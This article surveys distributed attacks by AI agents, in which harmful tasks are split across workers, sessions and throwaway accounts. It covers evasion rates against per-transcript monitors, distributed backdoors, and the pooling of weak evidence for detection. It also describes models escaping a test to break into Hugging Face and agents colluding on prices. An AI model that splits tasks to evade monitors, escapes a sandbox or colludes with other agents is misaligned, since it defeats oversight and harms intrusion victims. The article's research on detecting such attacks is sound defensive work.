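# Distributed attacks by AI agents: split tasks, throwaway identities and the problem of attribution

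## What a distributed attack by AI agents is

In a distributed attack by AI agents, someone pursues one harmful aim through several agents, accounts or sessions, giving each a part that looks harmless on its own. The experiments and known incidents mostly involve break-ins to computer networks, but the same method would work for fraud or surveillance. The companies that run AI models have trouble detecting such attacks because their usual safeguard is a program that scores one record of activity at a time. Investigators have a similar problem, since they may hold several fragments of an operation without knowing that the fragments belong together or who was behind them.

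### Agents, workers and their records

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. The model writes a command or a search query, a program runs it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model picks the next step. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model's context is everything in its input at a given moment. A transcript is the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did during one run.

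Developers often join agents into teams. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, holds the whole task, splits it into parts and gives each part to a worker, another agent with a fresh context. The orchestrator can also be an ordinary program. In Anthropic's research tool, a lead agent analyses the user's question, makes a plan and starts several workers. Each worker receives an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. When Anthropic's engineers asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the team of agents found them by dividing up the search, while a single agent running one search after another failed.

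A worker's transcript therefore contains only what the orchestrator passed on and what the worker's own tools returned. Engineers want this isolation for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to diagnose a technical fault. Loading the customer's order history would add thousands of irrelevant words to its context, so a separate worker reads the history and returns a summary of a few dozen words.

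To use a model that runs on someone else's computers, a person or company opens an account with the model's provider. The account is linked to a name, usually a means of payment, and the internet addresses its user connects from. A session is one stretch of work under an account, with its own context and transcript. One account can run many sessions at once, and one person can in principle open many accounts. A throwaway identity is an account, address or name that its user can abandon and replace with little effort or expense.

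### Who can see which records

The provider sees transcripts and account details. It sees the attacked network only through what the agent's tools bring back into the context, and it does not see sessions with other providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on private hardware leaves no transcript with any provider.

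A cloud host, which rents out the machines where an agent's tools run, sees which customer rented a machine, when it started and stopped, and where its traffic went. It can usually tell much less about what the software on the machine is for. The victim has logs of logins, requests, files read and data sent out, but not the agents' prompts.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these views can differ. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system acting through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated computing environments). From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched, but it could not tell which model had carried out the intrusion. Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a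 Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covered about 17,600 actions, which its staff had recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox.

OpenAI, whose own models had escaped from an internal test, held the other half of the evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff first found signs of a connection on July 20, four days after the victim's public disclosure. Files that OpenAI had preserved contained credentials Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company that OpenAI was also examining. One agent had also taken over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a relay. None of these companies could have reconstructed the whole attack from its own records. Providers do share what they find, but Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026)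 describes sharing with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the provider.

### The definition and its boundaries

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition. An attacker splits a single harmful objective into subtasks and runs them in separate agent contexts under different user accounts, so that each transcript looks benign but together they do harm. A standard monitor is a program that scores one transcript at a time for signs of misuse. An attacker who uses one account but opens a new session for each subtask creates much the same difficulty for such a monitor, so it makes sense to count that as a distributed attack too. Separate accounts add a further obstacle because no shared name links the sessions.

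Whether part of an attack "appears benign" is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, a standard monitor still caught some distributed attacks, though only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. A part that reads a file can also look harmless to the provider but alarming to the victim, who knows that nobody should be reading that file.

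A denial-of-service flood is one of several things that can be confused with a distributed attack. In a flood, thousands of machines send requests to one target until it can no longer answer. Like the steps of a distributed attack, each request is harmless alone. But the machines all do the same thing, the harm comes from volume, and losing any one machine changes nothing. The parts of a distributed attack differ from one another and often build on one another's results, and the total activity may be small. The literature does not always separate the two. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares "swarm attacks" to such floods, but under the same heading it includes fleets of agents that each gather partial information for someone to combine. Its "heterogeneous attacks", in which an adversary divides subtasks among models with different skills and safeguards,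 are closer to the definition of Brown and colleagues.

An attacker can also split a harmful task over successive turns of one conversation. The pieces may be just as harmless individually, but they all appear in a single transcript, which a standard monitor can review. Brown and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that is easier to defend against. They also exclude older work in which an attacker asks a model a series of harmless questions and combines the answers, because the model there only supplies information, whereas an agent takes actions.

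Agents can coordinate harmfully even when there is no attacker and nobody has given them parts of a plan. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as rival sellers, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

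The Hugging Face intrusion mostly fits this category. Agents in separate test runs found one another through a file store and left notes there while seeking answers to the test they were taking. No outsider gave them that aim. Their individual transcripts also looked suspicious. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system over a set of the runs and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' actions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the case alongside a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators deliberately divided their work among Claude agents to get past safeguards. It draws the same lesson from both cases, that a group of agents can lack a safety property that every member has. The difference still matters for defenders, because a monitor that reads each transcript well has a fair chance of catching agents that drift into misconduct openly,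 but a much poorer chance of catching an orchestrator that makes every task look harmless before assigning it.

Legitimate teams of agents also split up tasks, which makes attacks much harder to detect. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes one lead agent and 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox, that together wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. People also split tasks to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports a set-up in which an expensive model plans and cheaper ones do the work. On a test of hard web searches, it reached 96 percent of the expensive model's performance at 46 percent of the cost. Splitting a task is therefore not evidence of misuse in itself. Nor is leaving the wider purpose out of a worker's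 instructions, since the worker that summarises order histories doesn't need that information either.

Martin's team differs from a distributed attack in its oversight. A single operator ran all thousand agents, a classifier checked each command before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action afterwards. A provider looking at a distributed attack has no such operator to rely on, because only the attacker sees the whole operation.

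### Sixteen steps, under one account or sixteen

Suppose an attacker wants to copy a company's customer list out of its network, and the job takes sixteen steps. The early steps are to find out what systems the company runs, the middle ones are to gain access and find the list, and the last ones are to copy it and move the copy outside. Sixteen is an arbitrary number, and real operations can run to thousands of actions.

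In the simple version, one agent carries out all sixteen steps under one account. In the distributed version, an orchestrator gives each step to a different worker with its own account, describes the step as a routine technical chore, and collects the results. The attacker also rents separate machines for the workers.

| Observer | One agent, one account | Sixteen workers, sixteen accounts |
|---|---|---|
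| Model provider | One transcript with all sixteen steps in order, up to the removal of the list | Sixteen short transcripts, each with one chore and no stated purpose, under sixteen names |
| Cloud host | One customer's machine, busy throughout, with traffic to one company | Several short-lived machines under different names, each with a little traffic to that company |
| Attacked company | Sixteen actions in its logs, from one outside address | The same sixteen actions in its logs, from many addresses |
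| Attacker | The aim and the results | The aim, the plan, and every result that passes through the orchestrator |

The company's view changes least, because however the attacker divides the work, somebody still has to read the list and send it out from the company's own machines. The provider's view changes a great deal. It still has all sixteen steps in storage, but it lacks the plan that joins them and a reason to compare these sixteen transcripts out of the many thousands it holds. Brown and colleagues built this gap into their experiments by letting the monitor read the workers' transcripts but never the orchestrator's. If the attacker spreads the accounts over four providers, each provider might hold only four of the steps.

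Splitting an attack among several agents costs the attacker more. Anthropic's engineers report that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, as a single agent on equivalent tasks. They also found that worker agents with vague instructions misread their tasks or repeated one another's searches. These errors are presumably more common when the orchestrator must conceal the purpose of each step.

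A middle version of the attack, with sixteen workers under one account, helps separate the effect of splitting the task from the effect of using many accounts. The provider has sixteen innocent-looking transcripts, all linked by the shared account. If a defender catches this version but misses the full one, which uses multiple accounts, then the attack evaded detection because of the extra accounts and not because of the splitting alone.

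### Three claims

People who worry about distributed attacks tend to conflate three claims that could each be true or false independently of the others. One is that splitting a task hides its aim, so that nobody who reads a single worker's transcript can tell what the work is for. Brown and colleagues' result with a standard monitor supports this claim. But they built their own defence on a possibility that counts against it, that subtasks inherit faint common features from the objective they serve.

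Another claim, which has exceptions, is that throwaway identities hide the connection between the parts of an attack. Linking means judging that several records belong to one operation. Investigators can still link sixteen names if the transcripts share a target, a pattern of timing or a stolen password. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) traced malware work to one Russian-speaking operator who ran several accounts behind proxies and short-lived hosting.

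The most ambitious claim is that split tasks and throwaway identities together defeat attribution, which means judging which system, person or organisation was behind an operation. Schroeder de Witt expects attribution to become exceedingly difficult when many agents cooperate to get past safeguards. Attribution can fail even when a defender has linked the accounts involved, because being sure that sixteen accounts had one owner doesn't reveal who the owner was. The Hugging Face case is a weak counterexample. The two companies had matched their evidence within days of the disclosure, but the organisation behind the agents had kept their logs, came forward and helped, and a deliberate attacker would do none of that.

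## Splitting a task so that no part shows the aim

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into smaller ones, gets a model that would refuse the whole task to carry out the parts, and combines the results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from direct harm, where a single message shows the harmful intent and a monitor needs no context to see it. In a decomposition attack, the intent shows only in some set of messages taken together. Because an alarm on the first message would reflect luck or prejudice, the benchmark credits a monitor only for an alarm raised after the messages contain enough evidence and before the agent executes the harmful step.

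Decomposition also differs from a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A successful jailbreak produces a forbidden output, which an output filter may still block, but a decomposition attack may never produce one. Researchers studied decomposition first with questions, then with steps in one conversation, and only in 2026 with agents working under separate accounts.

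### Harmless questions whose answers combine

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the target model only answers questions. The attacker's small model received a hazardous multiple-choice question in biology or chemistry. It wrote several narrower questions for a larger model behind a safety filter, then used the replies to choose an option. The hazardous questions came from WMDP, a public test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers kept only those the filter flagged.

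The attack's score, called leakage, measures how much it raised the attacker's confidence in the right answer. If p is the small model's confidence before the attack and q its confidence afterwards, the leakage is q × log(q/p). Multiplying by q gives more weight to attacks that end with high confidence in the right answer. Increases from 10 to 90 percent and from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

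When the model Mistral-7B was the attacker, average leakage in biology was 0.95 with splitting, compared with 0.43 with PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Splitting also set off the filter less often, about 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. An attack typically took six exchanges. In chemistry, Mistral-7B's advantage from splitting was too small to distinguish from noise. A second attacker model, Llama-8B, did better with splitting than with PAIR in both subjects.

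Glukhov and colleagues also proved that a provider can't prevent this without making the model less useful. Suppose the provider wants each exchange to leak no more than ε on average, and the worst possible question would leak L. It can return the real answer with probability ε/L and a blank otherwise. Honest users who meet this safeguard get real answers just as rarely, so if L is ten times ε, they get nine blanks in ten. Over k exchanges in separate contexts, the guaranteed limit on total leakage is kε, plus a further term if the answers depend on one another. Even without that term, a provider that wants to keep the total at ε must hold each exchange to ε/k, which makes blanks more common still. A provider might accept weaker guarantees than these worst-case ones, but the difficulty would remain, because the same answer can be useful to a student and to an attacker.

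Not every part has to be harmless, because an attacker who has two models can send each part to the one that will do it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Many harmful tasks consist of a hard but innocent piece and an easy but harmful one. In their main experiment, they used two models to write working programs with particular security flaws, across 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker downloadable model, added the flaw. The pair succeeded 43 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4, while either model alone succeeded about 3 percent of the time or less.

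Jones and colleagues also had each model do both steps itself, and these two models succeeded about 3 percent of the time or less. Splitting the task therefore helped because it combined a capable model with a compliant one. The gain was smaller when the weaker model was already fairly good at the whole job. Mixtral went from 25 percent alone to 31 percent with Claude's help. This set-up is awkward for a provider because Claude's transcript contains an ordinary programming question and a correct answer.

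These two studies reveal little about current safety training, partly because it had become too easy to get models to answer the questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in a leading misuse test without refusing. They therefore generated 4,800 harder candidates and kept those that capable models agreed on, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. About 1 percent survived, including the 50 biology questions used to compare attacks. An attacker could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

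GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of these questions correctly when asked directly. The best jailbreak reached 18.7 percent and splitting reached 50.6 percent. The direct score exaggerates the gain, because refusals counted as wrong answers, so GPT-5 scored below blind guessing. The attacker's own weak model, which scored near chance, is a fairer baseline. The advantage of splitting also depended on how often the target refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7 percent correctly when asked directly, and splitting reached 82.0 percent, below the best jailbreak's 88.7 percent.

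### Steps within one conversation

When the target is an agent, the parts are actions instead of answers. In the simplest arrangement, the agent carries out every step in one conversation, with the earlier steps still in its context. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* compiles 4,634 harmful tasks, including agent tasks, image requests and questions, each with a version broken into innocent-looking steps. The split versions succeeded 87 percent of the time on average against GPT-4o. A related workshop paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, reports that GPT-4o refused about 50 percent of the whole agent tasks and 10 percent of the split ones.

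A small, cheap model that reread the accumulated steps each time a new one arrived stopped 93 percent of the attacks. It remained effective when the attackers hid the harmful steps among many unrelated tasks. The researchers describe defending against this kind of attack as "surprisingly easy". GPT-4o also had every step in its context, so it presumably failed because it didn't routinely check what the steps added up to. A separate monitor can do that check, as long as it receives all the steps.

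### Workers under separate accounts

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed the shared context between subtasks. They built 253 harmful tasks, including falsifying audit records, financial crime and data theft, inside a simulated company with a code host, a database, a file store and a chat system. They gave seven agents each task whole, and then as a series of about six subtasks, clearing the conversation history after each subtask to imitate an attacker who keeps changing accounts.

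Six of the seven agents refused 88 to 96 percent of the whole tasks. When given the tasks in pieces, they refused at least one piece in only 6 to 17 percent of cases. Their rate of complete success rose from at most 2.8 percent to between 43 and 68 percent. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the effect has persisted through several generations of safety training since GPT-4o.

These figures probably slightly overstate how well splitting works for an attacker. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to divide cleanly into neutral steps, and many real crimes may not divide that way. They also measured whether the agents refused, with no outside monitor in place.

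The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, which has the same lead author as the 2025 benchmark, added the monitor and an orchestrator that had to plan as it went. Only the orchestrator received the full task. It ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It gave narrow jobs to workers running on GPT-5.2, a stronger model, without telling them what the jobs were for, and stored their results in a database so it could combine them. The tasks were ten of the harder exercises in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles in which the solver breaks into or takes apart a practice system to find a hidden string.

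On its own, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten puzzles. With ten workers, it solved an average of 36.7 percent when it hid the purpose of their jobs and 40.0 percent when it did not. The difference is a third of one puzzle, so hiding the purpose had little or no measurable effect on the attacker's success in this experiment.

Brown and colleagues then gave the transcripts to a standard monitor, a small model that had to tell attempts at such puzzles from ordinary software work. They compared the distributed attack with a plain request to GPT-5.2, an ordinary team of agents, and an attack split into steps within one conversation. With false alarms on about 5 percent of harmless sessions, the monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed in a single context. At modest false-positive rates, it caught the distributed attack only about 20 percent of the time. The distributed attack could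 also complete more than twice as many actions before an alarm. On average, the monitor stopped the single-conversation version while it was still gaining access, whereas the distributed version could more or less finish the break-in.

The 20 percent figure depends on what counts as catching an attack. In a later experiment in the same paper, the researchers mixed distributed attacks into simulated user traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. By that measure, a standard monitor caught 75 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one. At a hundred to one, it caught 55 percent with a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent. The experiments used different tasks and traffic, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that distributed attacks badly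 weaken a monitor that reads one transcript at a time, although it can still catch many such attacks.

### Splitting an attack inside one team of agents

An attacker may not need any accounts if the victim already runs a team of agents. The simplest weakness is in the agents' permissions. Suppose a company lets one agent read salary records but not contact the outside world, and lets another send email but not read the records. Each permission looks sensible to whoever reviews it. But if both agents can use the same shared folder, the first can save the records there and the second can email them out.

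Kothamasu and colleagues catalogued 335 actions that an agent could take in a simulated company, such as querying a database or posting a message, and every one was neutral by itself. The harm came from the order of the actions and from the particular file or recipient involved. One established defence tracks data instead of permissions and raises an alarm when something from an untrusted source reaches a sensitive destination. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, found that such tracking worked only while the path from source to destination was visible.

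Agents in a team also read what other agents write, and may act on it. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) describes how text planted in a plan, a memory store or a tool's output enters the agent's later context, where it can influence stages of the work that the attacker never touched. Schroeder de Witt counts jailbreaks that spread from agent to agent among the threats that no one will find by securing agents individually. But if the malicious instruction travels intact, a filter has a chance to catch it in every message that carries it. An attacker can avoid this only by splitting up the instruction itself.

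A backdoor is a hidden malicious behaviour that stays dormant until a specific trigger sets it off. A distributed backdoor is split among several agents so that no piece shows the aim. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the first one built for a team of language-model agents and reports success in 95 to 100 percent of sandbox trials.

Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same attack. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, they rebuilt it and ran it on five fairly small models. Of the 981 runs in which at least one piece got into the system, only 428, or 43.6 percent, ended with a complete and working backdoor. The success rate ranged from 14.5 to 72.1 percent, depending on the model. The backdoor needed all four pieces, and one could easily go missing if the agents worked slightly differently.

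The team's operator can at least watch every agent at once. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a detector that monitored each run as it unfolded. It flagged 99.5 percent of the attacks that went on to succeed, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. It raised false alarms on about 1 percent of the runs with nothing planted. The warning would be useful only if the operator could stop the run before the pieces came together. The detector relied heavily on the odd appearance of the planted text. When the researchers removed those cues, it raised the alarm later and transferred much less well from one set of tools to another.

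Watching every agent may not be enough either. In one of Hu and Wang's experiments, a monitor saw all the fragments of a disguised program and blocked none of 50 attacks. A second monitor, which had the method for decoding the fragments, blocked all 50. The researchers present it as an upper limit, and no real defender could count on having that method. A third monitor, previously exposed only to harmless traffic, looked for the structure of computer code in the combined text and did better than the first. But it did worse than chance when the hidden content was a harmful instruction in ordinary language.

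### The argument that a monitor of parts cannot object

People often conclude from such results that a monitor that reads one part at a time cannot, in principle, detect a split task. The argument is as follows.

1. Each part of the attack is harmless by itself.
2. A monitor that reads one part at a time can use only what is in that part.
3. A harmless part has nothing in it that distinguishes it from ordinary work.
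4. Therefore the monitor cannot object to the part without objecting just as often to ordinary work.

The second premise is true by the definition of a standard monitor. The first is roughly true of well-made attacks. Kothamasu and colleagues showed their subtasks one at a time to three safety classifiers, which rated about 97 percent of them benign, and human reviewers nearly always agreed. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is easy to mistake for the first. A request can be harmless and still be unusual. For example, few programmers ask for a list of every account on a server at three in the morning, but most who do have a good reason.

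Hu and Wang pulled the two premises apart mathematically. Take the probability distribution of everything the monitor might see in a part of ordinary work, and the corresponding distribution for parts of an attack. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event. It is 0 if the two kinds of part look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the distance is at most ε. Then for every monitor that reads single parts,

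share of attack parts flagged − share of ordinary parts flagged ≤ ε.

The inequality follows from the definition of the distance. A monitor is a rule for which observations to flag, and the probability that it flags an attack part can exceed the probability that it flags an ordinary part by at most ε. This also holds for monitors that make random choices. If ε is 0.05, a monitor that flags 2 percent of ordinary parts can flag at most 7 percent of attack parts, and even a larger or more capable model cannot exceed this limit. If ε is 0.6, the inequality does not rule out a good monitor.

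The argument's conclusion therefore holds only as far as its third premise does, and splitting a task doesn't by itself make that premise true. Hu and Wang ran an existing detector on attacks that were split but not otherwise disguised. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attack part as more suspicious than a random ordinary part, was between 0.82 and 0.84, where chance is 0.5. The score fell to about 0.5 only after they also made each part resemble ordinary output. Their attacks used three parts and one kind of hidden program, so the scores may not carry over to workers doing sixteen different jobs, although the inequality applies to both.

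A monitor's high score can also mislead. Hu and Wang found that a classifier that looked only at transcript length scored 0.94 on R-Judge, a public test of whether models can recognise unsafe agent behaviour. Its score fell to chance once the attacks were matched in length with the harmless examples.

### Traces of the aim

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how alike the parts look by having a safety classifier distinguish narrow questions derived from forbidden questions from those derived from permitted ones. It scored 0.60 on the same scale, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. The corresponding scores for jailbreaks were 0.71 and 0.89, so splitting weakened the signal considerably but did not remove it.

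The target model, GPT-5, answered only 48.3 percent of the narrow, supposedly innocent questions. The attack still worked about half the time, because the attacker could do without some of the answers. But an account that keeps getting refusals is much more conspicuous than the word "benign" suggests.

Traces survive because each part has to do some real work towards the aim, and at some point a part has to touch the actual target. Kothamasu and colleagues ran into this when they built their tasks. An action such as adding rows to a table was neutral in the abstract, but a safety filter would readily refuse it once the instruction named an audit log and a false date. An attacker can spread such details over several instructions but can't leave them out. The cross-account monitor of Brown and colleagues relies on these traces.

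The programming experiment by Jones and colleagues is the main exception. The strong model received a programming question that an honest customer could have sent word for word, so no monitor of that transcript, however good, would have had grounds to object. But the attacker then has to do everything suspicious with the weaker model. That works for adding a flaw to a finished program, but it would work less well for a long break-in where nearly every step is both difficult and aimed at the victim.

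### The plan and who holds it

The orchestrator has the whole plan, even when the workers' transcripts look innocent. If the orchestrator is a model on a provider's servers, the plan is in its transcript. Kothamasu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a hosted model, to divide their tasks, and gave it the full harmful task each time. A provider that watched for such requests would have had all the evidence in a single record.

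A careful attacker will therefore do the planning by hand or with a model on private hardware. The planner's ability then limits the attack. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, ten workers directed by gpt-oss-120b solved 36.7 percent of the puzzles without knowing their purpose, while workers directed by GLM-5, a stronger model whose weights are also public, solved 90 percent.

But GLM-5 also solved 90 percent of the puzzles by itself. It did better with workers only when it didn't disguise their jobs, and then it solved all ten. An attacker who ran GLM-5 privately without workers would therefore have solved at most one fewer puzzle, and would have left no transcript with any provider. Distributing the work makes sense mainly when the attacker's private model can plan the operation but can't carry it out. As downloadable models improve, they will be able to carry out the easier of these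 attacks alone and to plan harder ones that they can't yet carry out. Because GLM-5 solved nearly all ten puzzles alone, we can't tell from them how wide the gap between planning and execution is for attacks on well-defended companies.

### What splitting costs

Splitting a task often makes the results worse. When Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues broke up questions that a model was willing to answer directly, its score fell. Adding workers did not steadily improve results either. In the 2026 experiments by Brown and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b solved 23.3 percent of the puzzles with three workers, 36.7 percent with ten and 20 percent with twenty. These are averages over ten puzzles, so the exact peak means little.

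The quality of the plan made a larger difference. In a separate test on twelve puzzles, gpt-oss-120b directed GPT-5.2, with the whole attack in one conversation. The pair solved 41.7 percent when gpt-oss-120b passed on the full task, 27.8 percent when it fixed all the steps in advance, and 63.9 percent when it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. GPT-5.2 working alone solved 44.4 percent. Splitting a task can thus improve on the strong model's own performance, at least on puzzles of this kind, provided the planner keeps adjusting. But a planner that adjusts has to wait for each result before it sends out the next job. If the same holds across separate accounts, the jobs will come one after another and include details from earlier results, and an investigator could look for both patterns.

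Many split attacks fail even when no safeguard interferes. Kothamasu and colleagues found that 68 to 97 percent of the failures in split tasks, depending on the agent, came from mistakes in carrying out the work, and the rest from refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. They also tested a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which agreed to all 253 unsplit tasks but completed none.

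An attacker can try again after such failures, and a failed database query is less likely to alarm anyone than a refusal is. But each new attempt leaves more transcripts about the same target in the provider's records.

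## Detection thresholds and why weak evidence must be pooled

A standard monitor rates each transcript separately, so a provider can hold many faintly suspicious transcripts about one target without getting an alarm. Statisticians and security engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed, and showed why adding up weak evidence can work and why it often fails in practice.

### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

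The standard monitor that Brown and colleagues tested reads a request and everything before it in the session, then scores how suspicious the request looks from 0 to 1. The provider chooses a detection threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. The scores of harmless and harmful transcripts overlap, because a consultant who tests a client's network for weaknesses does much the same things as an attacker. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers.

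Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The curve always runs from 0 percent on both measures, when the monitor flags nothing, to 100 percent on both, when it flags everything. A better monitor has a higher curve between those points, but changing the threshold only moves a monitor along its own curve.

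Where to set the threshold depends on how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If b is the share of records that belong to an intrusion, d the recall and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

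share of alarms that are true = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Here b, the share of records that come from intrusions, is 20 in a million. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 67 percent of its alarms are true. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only 2 percent of its alarms are true. Recall matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, cutting recall from 100 to 70 percent reduces the share of true alarms only from 67 to 58 percent.

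Axelsson expected staff to have lost all trust in a detector by the time half of its alarms were false, based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A provider today can have a second model check each alarm before a person sees it. This reduces the work false alarms create for staff, but if the second model sees only the same innocent-looking transcript, it has little more evidence than the first.

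Axelsson also left open what he called the unit of analysis problem, which is how much data a detector should examine before we can say it missed an intrusion. He assumed ten records. A standard monitor's unit is one transcript, which is too small when an attacker splits a task across several.

### The sixteen steps in numbers

The theft of a customer list in sixteen steps shows how much the unit matters. Suppose that each step's score is independent of the others, that harmless steps' scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that malicious steps score 1 higher on average. These assumptions were chosen for convenience and are not based on measurements. Under them, an average malicious step doesn't stand out on its own, because about one harmless step in six scores higher.

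If one agent does everything, the monitor can add up the evidence from all sixteen steps in one transcript. The expected total is 16 higher than for a harmless transcript of the same length. Because the random errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is √16 = 4, which puts the attack's expected total 4 standard deviations above the harmless average. A threshold of 2.33 standard deviations above that average gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent and catches the attack about 95 percent of the time.

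Once each step has its own account, each transcript is only 1 standard deviation above the average, and the monitor has about a 9 percent chance of flagging each one, which gives about 1.5 true alarms. If the provider also handles 100,000 harmless transcripts, it gets 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 680 is true.

The chance that at least one of the sixteen parts raises an alarm is still 79 percent. This may help explain why the standard monitor in Brown and colleagues' experiments looked much better when a single refusal counted as catching the attack. But an investigator who follows up that alarm sees only one routine task, and still has to find the fifteen related ones among 100,000 other transcripts.

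Pooling means adding up the scores of several transcripts and applying the threshold to the total. The result depends on which transcripts go into the sum.

| What the monitor adds up | Shift, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided transcript | 4 | 95% |
| One of the sixteen parts | 1 | 9% |
| Exactly the right sixteen accounts | 4 | 95% |
| 100 accounts that include the sixteen | 1.6 | 23% |
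| 1,600 accounts that include the sixteen | 0.4 | under 3% |
| All 100,016 accounts | 0.05 | 1.1% |

Splitting the task destroyed none of the evidence, because a provider that adds up the records of the right sixteen accounts regains its 95 percent chance of detecting the attack. But it is hard to know which accounts those are. If the provider adds up 1,600 accounts, the noise from the 1,584 harmless ones nearly hides the signal, and the chance of an alarm is not much higher than the 1 percent it would be with no attack.

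The provider needs a reason besides high scores to group records, such as a common target. Among 100,000 harmless transcripts, the sixteen highest scores average about 3.8, far above the attack's average of 1, so a search by score alone would nearly always return innocent customers.

Good grouping would also ease the problem of rare attacks. Suppose a provider could sort all its traffic into groups of sixteen, with the attack in a group of its own. It would then have 6,250 harmless groups to judge instead of 100,000 harmless transcripts. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it would raise 0.6 false alarms on average and catch the attack 61 percent of the time. At the same rate, a monitor that judged each transcript separately would raise ten false alarms on average and catch each part of the attack 0.3 percent of the time.

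### How fast weak evidence adds up

The figures in the table come from one formula. If a sum covers m records, and k of them belong to an attack that shifts each score by μ standard deviations, the total shifts by kμ/√m of its own standard deviations, because the signal grows with k and the noise grows with √m. When every record belongs to the attack, k equals m and the shift is μ√m.

Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, worked out what this means for steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files. He imagined a criminal who hides a little data in each of many photographs. The investigator's program estimates how much hidden data each picture contains, but its errors are often larger than the hidden amounts. Ker found that if the investigator pools the estimates, the amount the criminal can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square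 root of the number of pictures. Four times as many pictures therefore allow only twice as much hidden data, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates.

Ker tested the pooling methods on 14,000 photographs. When the hidden data took up 0.3 percent of the available space, pooling was useless with ten pictures and unreliable with a hundred, but improved rapidly after that. *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) still describes the same basic design as typical, with a detector for single objects followed by a function that combines its outputs.

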